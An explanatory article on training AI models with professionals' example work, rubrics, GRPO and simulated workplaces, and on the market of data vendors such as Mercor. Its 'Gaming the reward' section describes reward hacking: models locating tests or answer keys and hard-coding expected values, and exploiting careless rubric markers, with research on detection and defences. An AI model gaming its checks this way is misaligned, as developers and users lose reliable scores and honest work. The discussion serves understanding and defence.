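# Training AI models on examples of professional work as a route to human-equivalent capability

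## The question, and what "human-equivalent" can mean

AI developers pay professionals to help train their models. A lawyer, banker or accountant writes a task like one a client or manager might set, an ideal answer, and a marking scheme listing what a good answer must contain. The developer then trains a model on this material. Attorneys can earn up to $400 an hour for this work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The recruiting extends well beyond law and finance. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article in The Verge and New York Magazine, the journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 of these workers and found listings for chefs, wildlife-conservation scientists, private investigators and rental-counter clerks.

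Can this practice bring AI models to the level of human professionals? Dzieza points to a tension between the industry's prediction of generally intelligent systems that will take over much of human mental work and its spending to automate that work one task at a time. It isn't obvious why a generally intelligent system would need a marking scheme for rental-counter clerks or, if such schemes are necessary, where the general system will come from. The answer also depends a good deal on what "the level of human professionals" means, since a model can match an accountant in one respect and fall far short in another.

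### What pretraining supplies, and what it leaves out

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic operation is to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text somewhat shorter on average than an English word.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described pretraining as a very dense kind of reward in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh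 Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. He said this was because the model gets some signal at every token, even where it had given the right one a probability of only 1%.

A model learns a lot this way, including grammar, facts, the layout of a contract and the rules of double-entry bookkeeping. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4, given ten worked examples, averaged 85.1% across a set of accountancy certification exams. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) cite that result and report a different kind of test, which the data company Mercor built with the finance-software firm Ramp. Accounting experts wrote 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month, with an ideal answer and a marking scheme for each task. In July 2026 the best of nine leading models met 56.4% of the criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely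 right on all eight of its attempts, and Benchek and colleagues conclude that such a system "cannot yet close the books unsupervised". Mercor had kept only companies whose tasks earlier models did badly, so the scores probably understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping.

One of their tasks illustrates the gap better than the averages do. A law firm pays some costs on its clients' behalf. Some of these count as advances, which the firm carries as an asset until it recovers the money, and others count as the firm's own expenses. The task is to reconcile the advances with the books at the end of December and check that the firm has classified each cost correctly. One of the stronger models made 41 tool calls, confirmed that the totals agreed, and caught a $2,950 labelling error. But it missed $23,500 of contract-attorney fees that the firm had wrongly booked as an expense. The model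 had found the bills but never opened the document that specified how to treat them. It also assumed that nothing needed correcting because the advances account had a zero balance, when the balance was zero because of the mistake. It met 11 of the 24 criteria.

Textbooks explain the difference between an asset and an expense, but they are less good at conveying when to distrust a zero in the accounts. The web, and so the text a model learns from, contains far more finished documents than records of the steps that produced them. Published accounts show the balances but omit which of two conflicting invoices the accountant believed, whom they phoned about it, and the discarded first version of the schedule. Much of the rest (ledgers, internal emails, drafts with a manager's comments in the margin) never leaves the firm. In some of the work Dzieza describes, contractors address this gap by writing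 out every step they took to reach an answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model can follow the same steps later.

### What post-training adds

Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. It takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers that people or other models have written or chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score might come from a program that tests code or from a rubric, which is an expert's marking scheme.

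Reinforcement learning gives a model much less information to learn from than pretraining does. Bricken compared it to learning chess when the only information is whether the game was won. A learner that never succeeds gets nothing to learn from. Sholto Douglas, the other Anthropic researcher in the interview, said this is less of an obstacle for language models than it was for earlier systems, which spent a long time working out the basic mechanics of their world before they scored at all. A pretrained model can already do some of the tasks some of the time, so it collects rewards from the start. On this account, pretraining provides rough competence and post-training makes it more dependable. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

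From about 2022 to 2024, the human part of post-training consisted largely of people writing sample replies for chatbots and rating the chatbots' own replies, often by choosing the better of two. This made the models pleasant and fluent but not reliably right, partly because, as Douglas said, people are poor judges of which answer is better and tend to favour the longer one. Software was the exception because a computer can check whether code runs, so the models improved at it by trial and error. Dzieza reports that AI companies then began making comparable tests for everything else, and paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what counts as good work.

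Simulated workplaces came next. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor builds them for its tests. A team of bankers, consultants or lawyers spends five to ten days completing an invented project, with members playing roles such as partner and associate and one expert playing the customer. The project produces an average of 166 files, and experts then write tasks that a model can solve only by working through those files. Dzieza found contractors building the same kind of setting for AI developers, on teams with names like "Management Consulting World No. 133". Contractors also still rate models' work, but more strictly than before, marking a financial memo or legal brief against a detailed rubric (Fortune, 2026).

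### Three kinds of parity

Someone who says a model is as good as an accountant at a medium-sized firm might mean at least three different things.

**Task parity** means that a model matches professionals on set tasks. For example, a manager gives an accountant and a model the same year of records, tax workbook and page of instructions. Each fills in a copy of the workbook, and a reviewer who doesn't know which is which has no reason to prefer the accountant's.

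This is the easiest kind of parity to measure. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each drawn from the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and by people. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied. If graders declare a tie in a fraction *t* of comparisons, two equally good workers each win (1 − *t*)/2 of the time, so the "won or tied" share for each is (1 + *t*)/2. With ties in 10% of comparisons, parity is therefore 55%, not 50%. The measure is also noisy, since two expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

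A rubric measures an answer against set criteria, which in *APEX-Accounting* are written so that the expert's ideal answer scores 100%. An ordinary accountant seeing the files for the first time would presumably score less, so a model that meets 56% of the criteria isn't necessarily 56% as good as that accountant.

**Job parity** means matching professionals on a whole job over time. Over a year, the accountant does twelve monthly closes, each starting from the books as the previous close left them. If a client only partly explains a payment, the accountant has to remember to ask for the rest later. The accountant also has to decide what work needs doing when nobody has set a task.

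Tests of set tasks leave most of this out, as their makers acknowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues include the full context of each task in the request, though in real work, finding out what the task is can take much of the effort. They also exclude work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Benchek and colleagues drop any task that would require a person to step in, and they note that this leaves out knowing when to ask a question instead of proceeding on an assumption, a skill that staff accountants use constantly.

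Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession. The rest went on learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. A model that mastered the core activities would lack less than the remaining 53% of the job, since some of those meetings exist only because people have to coordinate with one another. But other meetings are a necessary part of the job, such as those in which an accountant finds out what the client wants.

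Coverage is thin even within the part of work that does divide into tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks, and the 29 public tests in its index cover 924 of those tasks, or about one in twenty. (The index leaves out tests that models have already mastered.)

Time raises the standard in another way. A model that gets a monthly close right 95% of the time would look excellent on a test, but if its errors are independent, its chance of a year without a bad close is about 54% (0.95¹²). Human accountants make mistakes too, which is why firms have reviewers. Job parity depends on whether the model's errors are of a kind that it, or someone near it, will catch before they spread into the next month.

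**Learner parity** means matching professionals' ability to learn new work. An accountant might move to a firm with different software, a different chart of accounts and some unwritten rules. After a week of trial and error and perhaps a dozen questions, the accountant is doing useful work, and still knows how to do it the following month. The accountant has high sample efficiency, meaning they need little data or practice to become competent.

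Even the researchers most confident about the training were careful on this point in 2025. Douglas told Patel that there was no evidence that models were as sample-efficient as people. Patel complained that a model may become quite useful during a long session and then lose everything when it ends. Developers partly remedied this by letting the model keep written notes and read them later. Douglas thought it was an open question whether notes would be enough or whether the weights would have to change.

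It seems best to judge learner parity by results. If a model reads the new firm's manual in a minute, keeps good notes and does the work properly a month later, it has learned the system for any purpose the firm cares about, even if a person would have spent a week learning it in a very different way.

A model can have task parity without the other two. A developer might train one on ten thousand tax workbooks, all in the same software, until reviewers can't tell its work from a colleague's. The training didn't include a client who forgets to reply, or an error from January that surfaces in April, so the model's score on workbooks doesn't measure whether it can handle such problems. If the firm then changes its software and the model does poorly until the developer commissions new examples, it lacks learner parity.

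Learner parity doesn't guarantee the ability to do a particular task either. A graduate on the first day at the firm has learner parity but can't yet do the workbook. Job parity and learner parity overlap, since any real year in a job involves learning something new, but a stable enough job might require very little learning.

### Four views

People hold four main views on how far this training can go. The first is that present methods will automate most office work, without another breakthrough, once developers have enough tasks and a reliable way to score them. The second, which Patel has argued for, is that needing so many examples shows that models lack people's ability to learn a job by doing it. The third is that recent progress came mainly from more computing power and better algorithms, with expert data playing a minor part. The fourth is that parts of a job, such as unwritten knowledge,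 trust and responsibility for the outcome, can't be written up as tasks with a marking scheme, so a model could master every task that can be written up and still be unable to hold the job.

These views are partly compatible. Someone might expect more examples to bring task parity across most office work and still agree with Patel that learner parity is a long way off. The views are hardest to reconcile on job parity. An optimist about examples expects it to follow once the tasks are varied and long enough, while a sceptic thinks no collection of tasks, however large, would produce it.

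## How a piece of expert work becomes a training signal

In a credit memo, a bank's analyst recommends whether to lend to a company and on what terms. Suppose a packaging manufacturer asks to borrow $8 million over five years, with payments of about $2 million a year. Its accounts show cash earnings of $3 million, enough to cover the payments 1.5 times, and the bank's policy requires at least 1.25. But $600,000 of those earnings came from an insurance payout after a warehouse fire. Without the payout, coverage falls to 1.2, below the bank's minimum. An experienced analyst notices this and recommends lending over seven years instead, which cuts the payments to about $1.5 million a year and raises coverage to about 1.6.

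An AI developer who has paid for this memo can train a model to reproduce it, or can have the model write its own memos and score them. In the second case, the analyst mainly helps decide what counts as a good score.

### Imitating the analyst

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the request and the borrower's files, and learns to predict the analyst's memo one token at a time. Write *x* for the request and files, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the memo. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

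*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the analyst's next token. A token that the model was certain of adds nothing to the sum. One that it thought 50% likely adds 0.69, and one that it thought 1% likely adds 4.6. Most of the learning therefore happens where the analyst wrote something the model didn't expect, such as the sentence that subtracts the insurance payout.

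The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining and has the same advantage of giving the model feedback at every token. A 2,000-word memo supplies well over 2,000 corrections. Douglas told Patel that an example of this kind is among the best things a developer can have, though often very expensive to produce.

However, the loss does not weight tokens by their importance. A model might predict the analyst's phrasing almost perfectly but give "1.5" where the analyst wrote "1.2". Its loss would be low, but it would recommend a loan that the bank should refuse.

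Imitation also covers only the situations that the expert showed. During training the model always continues from the analyst's words, but in use it has to continue from what it has written itself. If it takes a figure from the wrong year's column on the first page, the example doesn't show how to notice the mistake and go back, because the analyst never made it. Developers often add a second stage of training for this reason. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trained a small model to produce office documents, used 3,000 demonstrations to teach it to inspect files and operate tools. The model then practised on 1,000 different tasks with reinforcement learning, partly so that it would learn to recover from errors.

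### Learning from comparisons

It takes much less time to choose between two memos than to write one. In preference training, the model writes two memos for the same borrower and a person picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that reads a memo and outputs a single number, *r*. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers memo A to memo B is

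*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

so a gap of 1 between the two numbers corresponds to a 73% chance of choosing A. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to write memos that get high numbers.

A reward model can learn from preferences about anything people can compare, including tone and layout. But it also learns the raters' habits, including the liking for length that Douglas described. A rater with ten minutes for each pair might well choose the twelve-page memo because it looks thorough, without recalculating the coverage. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse, because padding a memo is an easier way to raise the reward score than improving the credit analysis. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI,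 notes that reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit to length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. A choice between two memos also gives little information about the rater's reasons. Memo B may have lost only because of its layout.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some parts of the memo, such as the earnings and coverage ratio, have right answers that a developer can store and a program can compare with the model's figures. This is a verifiable reward, and padding the memo doesn't raise it. A program can often check the whole result in mathematics and software, and training in these two fields produced the first strong reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

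Nobody has to demonstrate the intermediate steps. The developer can score the final answer alone, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of steps that tended to come before correct answers, such as trying a second method or going back after a contradiction. Douglas thought pretrained models already had some of these behaviors, so that even a single training example could bring out backtracking.

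This training may add ability, or it may only make existing ability more dependable. Patel cited a Tsinghua University paper which found that a pretrained model, given enough tries, could answer questions as well as its reasoning counterpart. Douglas replied that the experiments had probably used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and that reinforcement learning had taught programs to play Go and chess beyond human level. Even if the training only makes models more dependable, it would still be valuable to a bank, because a model that gets the coverage right on its first attempt is more useful than one that writes one good memo in a hundred, unless someone can pick out the good one.

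Many developers and researchers train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "policy" means the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced the algorithm. It works as follows when applied to the memo.

1. The model writes several memos for the same borrower. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
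2. A program scores them. Suppose it checks ten figures in each of four memos and finds 2, 5, 5 and 8 of them correct, which gives rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. The mean is 0.5. The squared differences from it are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.045, so the standard deviation is about 0.21. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The four advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.
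4. Training raises the probability of every token in the memo that scored 0.8 and lowers the probability of every token in the memo that scored 0.2. The two middling memos contribute almost nothing.
5. The updated model writes new rollouts, for this borrower or another, and the cycle repeats.

The algorithm keeps each update small by clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout, and let *A* be the advantage. For each token, the algorithm maximises the smaller of ρ*A* and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*, where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically about 0.2. With ε at 0.2, once a token in a good memo has become 20% more likely, that batch of rollouts stops pushing its probability up. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of the model.

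GRPO adapts proximal policy optimisation, which trains an additional network to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead. This saves memory, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it often requires far more samples per task. In DeepSeek's experiment, a model that had already learned from worked solutions improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on school-level word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

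GRPO's feedback is crude because all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. A correct paragraph about the insurance payout therefore becomes less likely if it is in a bad memo. Correct paragraphs appear more often in good memos, so the error shrinks over many rollouts, which is one reason the method needs so many of them.

### When every attempt fails

If all four memos score zero, the mean is zero and so is every difference from it. The formula would divide zero by zero, and in practice the algorithm sets the advantages to zero and learns nothing from the task. The same happens when every memo is perfect. If attempts are either right or wrong, and each has a probability *p* of being right, a group of *G* rollouts is wasted with probability

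*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a task on which the model succeeds 10% of the time. With eight rollouts per group, 43% of groups provide no training signal. At a success rate of 1%, the share is 92%, so the model gets the least feedback on the tasks where it has the most to learn. Larger groups help, but they need proportionally more computing power.

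Training on expert examples first can reduce this problem. If imitating a few hundred memos raised the success rate from 1% to 30%, the share of wasted groups would fall from 92% to about 6%. *DeepSeekMath* and *Agent-R²* both put imitation before reinforcement learning.

Demonstrations aren't always necessary, though. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) trained models to use software tools without an imitation stage, using rewards that gave partial credit. Douglas described the choice of whether to use demonstrations as a trade-off between spending on computing power and on people's time, and said the balance depends partly on how good the model's starting point is for the task. If he is right, stronger pretrained models should need fewer demonstrations to get started, but their attempts would still have to be scored.

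Developers also choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Dzieza found contractors whose job was to write "stumpers", requests that a model fails. A task the model always fails is no more useful for training than one it always passes, unless partial credit separates the failures. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Surge AI, describes experts who test each task on leading models as they write it, and adjust it until the models succeed only some of the time.

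Other repairs change the algorithm. Bansal and colleagues mention one variant that draws new samples when a group's scores are all the same, and another that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. With that division, four memos scoring 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 get exactly the same advantages as the four above, so if the difference is only noise in the scoring, it affects training as much as a real difference would.

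### Rubrics as rewards

A program can check the coverage ratio but not whether the memo draws the right conclusion from it. The analyst can write a rubric for that. The right-hand column shows the marks for one memo, in which the model removed the payout and calculated coverage of 1.2, but didn't mention the bank's minimum and recommended the five-year loan as requested.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
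|---|---|---|
| Removes the $600,000 insurance payout from earnings | 5 | Yes |
| States that coverage is 1.2 and that this is below the bank's minimum of 1.25 | 5 | No |
| Recommends a longer term, or another change that brings coverage above the minimum | 4 | No |
| Identifies dependence on one large customer as a risk | 3 | Yes |
| Describes the business, its management and the purpose of the loan | 3 | Yes |

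The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, here 11/20 or 0.55. GRPO can use this number as it used the share of correct figures. Professional rubrics are longer. Most tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026), a ByteDance test, have 15 to 40 true-or-false checks with weights from 1 to 10. A language model drafts the checks, an expert rewrites them, and at least one other expert reviews the result.

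No analyst could mark the many thousands of memos that a training run produces, so another language model does it. This marker, which researchers usually call a "judge" or "verifier", reads the memo and the rubric and gives a verdict on each criterion. Its job is easier than the analyst's, because even someone who knows little about lending can check whether a memo says that coverage is below 1.25. Marking can also be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on it for a small run of 50 training steps.

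A small amount of expert grading can guide a much larger amount of training. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite search queries. In their method, experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. The researchers turn the explanations into a four-part rubric and check the marker that applies it against held-out expert judgements. The marker then scores rewrites throughout training, which here used 79,000 questions. A reward combining the rubric with an automatic check separated the rollouts in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward. Search results improved modestly, by at most about 7%.

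Gunjal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with rubrics scored higher than imitating expert answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. They trained a model with seven billion weights on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. Imitating expert answers gave a score of 20.4%. Reinforcement learning with an overall mark out of ten gave 23.9%, or 31.7% when the marker could see a reference answer. Using the physicians' rubrics instead gave 34.8%. Rubrics written by a model gave 35.9% when the model derived them from the reference answers and 32.0% when it wrote them without seeing those answers.

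Showing the marker a good answer produced the largest single gain, nearly eight points. Turning that answer into a rubric added another three or four. Good reference answers seem to have mattered more than the rubric format, and an expert who supplied an answer didn't also have to write the rubric. However, the marker in training, an inexpensive OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, also graded the medical test, so the trained models may partly have learned to write answers that this particular marker scores highly.

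Later work reports large gains from small collections of tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained a model with four billion weights on about 900 expert-written tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria. On similar tasks it hadn't seen, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about level with a model some sixty times larger that hadn't been trained on these tasks. This was a single training run, and Surge AI, like Scale AI, sells expert data. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained on 1,000 to 3,000 tasks with rubrics did better than models trained by imitation or on final answers alone.

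But imitation can come close to rubric training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a small model on seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue. The untrained model averaged 39.2. Imitating published example answers raised the average to 45.0, and standard rubric training raised it to 45.6. On a test of graduate-level science, however, imitation lowered the model's score by five points, while rubric training raised it by nearly four. The advantage of rubrics over imitation probably depends a lot on how good the imitated answers are.

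### Practising in a simulated workplace

So far the model has been given the borrower's papers. A real analyst has to find them, and so does a model in a simulated workplace, which developers call an RL environment. For the memo, the environment might be an isolated computer holding three years of accounts, the bank's lending policy, a few hundred emails and a mock loan system. The model receives a manager's request and can search the emails, open files and run a spreadsheet. After each action, the environment returns the result as text, and the model chooses its next action. When the model submits the memo, the scorer marks it and the environment resets for the next rollout.

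Environments differ in what the scorer looks at. In *Agent-R²*, the scorer compares the model's delivered files with reference files and a rubric. The developers deliberately left out any penalty for clumsy tool use, to avoid training the model to prefer particular tools. Other scorers also look at the steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on rubrics, gives the usual reason, which is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a memo might correctly recommend the seven-year loan, but only because longer loans are common in that industry.

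In an environment, a model's actions have consequences. Surge AI's CoreCraft simulates a company's customer support. In one of its tasks, a search for "Vortex Labs" returns nothing because the system stores the name without the space. Weaker models accept the empty result and carry on, while better ones try another search. A finished document wouldn't show the failed search, so a model that only imitates documents has no chance to learn how to respond to it. Mehta and colleagues report training GLM 4.6, a large Chinese model, on CoreCraft with 16 rollouts per task. After one pass through the tasks, the model fully completed 36.8% of held-out tasks, up from 25.4%. They also report gains on tests of other kinds of work.

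### Gaming the reward

A model trained with reinforcement learning can find ways to raise its score that have little to do with the work, which researchers call reward hacking. This happens even with verifiable rewards. Douglas described models that work out what a test of their code is checking, sometimes by finding the test in leftover files, and write the expected values directly into the program. In the bank's environment, a model could similarly find the answer key in a folder and copy out "1.2". Developers can keep the key where the model can't access it, but they have to think of every place where it might leak.

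The marker is an obvious weak point in rubric-based training. The second criterion in the table asks for two things, and the sample memo supplied only one. A careless marker might see "1.2", give full credit and raise the reward from 0.55 to 0.80. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a marker gives credit wrongly. A small model was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the marker, and three much stronger models checked the marker's verdicts. On medical questions, the three unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit early in training, and 65% by the end. The largest group of errors, about a third, came from accepting half of a two-part requirement.

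A better marker greatly reduced the problem. The share of rejected credits on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini as their marker the year before, so their gains on HealthBench may be somewhat overstated.

Even when marking is accurate, the rubric may reward the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong models compare a model's answers from before and after training with the better marker. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4% when they were not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% went to checking for errors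 or unwanted material. This imbalance is natural, because an analyst can list what a memo should contain but cannot list every way it might mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. In a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a hard one. The sample memo gets more than half the points even though it recommends the wrong loan, and a model can usually learn to describe a company's management long before it learns to judge a borrower. In the paper's experiment, rubric training on medical questions raised the model's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to check whether an answer made the right decision for the patient. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of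 the physicians' criteria for that case.

The experimenters then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of them. This recovered about a third of the loss. In the bank's rubric, the first three criteria would form one group because together they make up the lending decision. The sample memo would then score 6/20, or 0.30, instead of 0.55. Their full method also cancels a group's points under certain conditions, such as when the answer delays urgent care. This method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, better than ordinary rubric training but still well below the untrained model.

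The model trained by imitation scored 66.3. In that experiment, copying good answers taught the model more about what mattered to a patient than practising against a rubric did. The result doesn't hold everywhere, since rubric training improved the model's writing on a comparable measure. Both studies used small models and relied mainly on other models to judge quality, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

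Developers have several defences, most of which start before training. Mehta and colleagues describe authors who mark a reference answer by hand and check that the marker agrees. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and check that the marker's verdict flips too. One criterion told a poem to avoid alliteration, and the marker flagged "his heart", so the author had to specify what counted. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates the search for defects in a rubric and repairs them before any model trains on it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a marker to see when a model begins to exploit one and to test methods for detecting it.

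Other defences work during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the criteria keep changing. Every 20 steps, a stronger marker also grades the model's answers. If the ordinary marker's scores diverge from the stronger one's, the model is probably learning to raise its score without improving its answers. A heavier penalty for drifting from the original model also limits gaming, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a penalty strong enough to restore the quality of medical answers also stopped the model from learning much.

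None of this helps with standards that nobody thought to write down. To find them, *FinProBench* (2026), a test of financial work, derives its rubrics from documents that practitioners wrote for their jobs. A bank's old memos might show that its analysts always explain a one-off gain in the opening paragraph, although no policy requires it. Collecting such documents and checking the rubrics drawn from them takes more of the experts' time.

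## The market that supplies expert work

A developer that wants a thousand credit memos with rubrics can recruit credit analysts itself or pay a data company to find the analysts, check their work and let them go when the order is finished.

### Who sells what

Many of the sellers, including Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake, Turing and micro1, run networks of freelance professionals. Some started in recruitment. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. According to Dzieza, they switched to recruiting people to write training data because so many AI developers asked for them. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, began offering its users training-data work in 2025.

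The advertised size of a network is a poor guide to how many people work in it. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes of more than five million experts. Eight months earlier, Mercor had said that around 30,000 people worked on its platform each week, or 0.6% of five million. The larger figure presumably includes many people who signed up and are waiting for a project.

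Other companies sell simulated workplaces. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Their examples of environments include copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal, each with tasks and a grader. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent* (2026) reports that Mechanize, a startup founded in 2025, builds environments, tests and grading systems, mainly for software engineering.

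The networks have moved into this business too. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for models to practise on. Foody had backed Deeptune himself, as Dina (2026) notes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. One founder told Barber and Denain that the networks add value by putting people on a project faster than a developer could hire them.

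Developers are also doing more of the work in-house. This saves them the vendor's margin and hides what they are training for. In some fields, such as AI research, they already employ the experts. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers working on a project code-named Mercury. OpenAI paid them $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for deals such as restructurings and stock-market listings.

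More is public about Mercor's finances than about its rivals', though some of the figures come from the company. In November 2026 Foody announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, double the October 2025 valuation. The sum includes shares that employees sold, and Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor has not said how much of the total those sales make up. Foody also said that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, up from $1 billion four months earlier.

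Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report from financial documents that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. This is compatible with Foody's claim of $2 billion in annualised revenue. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve, so the claim implies about $167 million in June, more than a quarter of the half-year total. But Mercor's projects stop and start, so its revenue may not stay at that level.

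Contractors receive about two-thirds of revenue, according to *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the same documents by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

About 91% of Mercor's half-year revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In a forecast made to raise money, Mercor told investors that this share will fall below a third by 2030, as ordinary companies start paying it to test and train models on their own work. If a few large developers cut back or bring the work in-house before then, Mercor will have little other revenue.

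The available figures for the rivals are mainly valuations. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI, as of 2025, and $2.2 billion for Turing. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 at a price that valued the company at about $29 billion.

### One project, from interview to cancellation

Mercor applicants start with a 20-minute video interview, according to Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors. An AI voice agent goes through the applicant's résumé and asks follow-up questions about their field. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times. For some roles, they also do a written exercise in which they judge a model's answers against a rubric.

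Katya, a pseudonym for one of the workers Dzieza interviewed, had moved from journalism to content marketing and then lost most of that work to AI. Her job interviewer was called Melvin and seemed to have read her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

Mercor then added Katya to a chat channel where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote requests to a chatbot, along with an ideal reply and a rubric for each request. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Two days after she started, the managers paused the project, and a few days later they cancelled it.

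A later project was nearly the same, except that she also had to find requests the model failed at. She had no more time per task and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to described this pattern of rising demands, shrinking time limits and falling pay. Workers who couldn't keep up lost their place. The television writer behind *I Work in Hollywood* signed up for 20 hours a week for two months but got 10 hours a week for two weeks before the project ended one morning without notice. On Surge AI's platform, workers often learn they have lost the job when they log in and find no tasks.

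Bad management explains some of this, but Dzieza traces much of it to the way developers buy data. Suppose a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry. It orders tasks from a vendor, whose chemists produce a batch. Work stops while the developer trains on the batch and looks at the result. The developer may then want a slightly different kind of task that takes longer than the vendor's price allowed for, so the vendor cuts pay or shortens the time limit. Next the developer may want only organic chemists, or biologists. Sometimes it is shopping around for a better price, and sometimes it doesn't know which data it needs until it has tried some.

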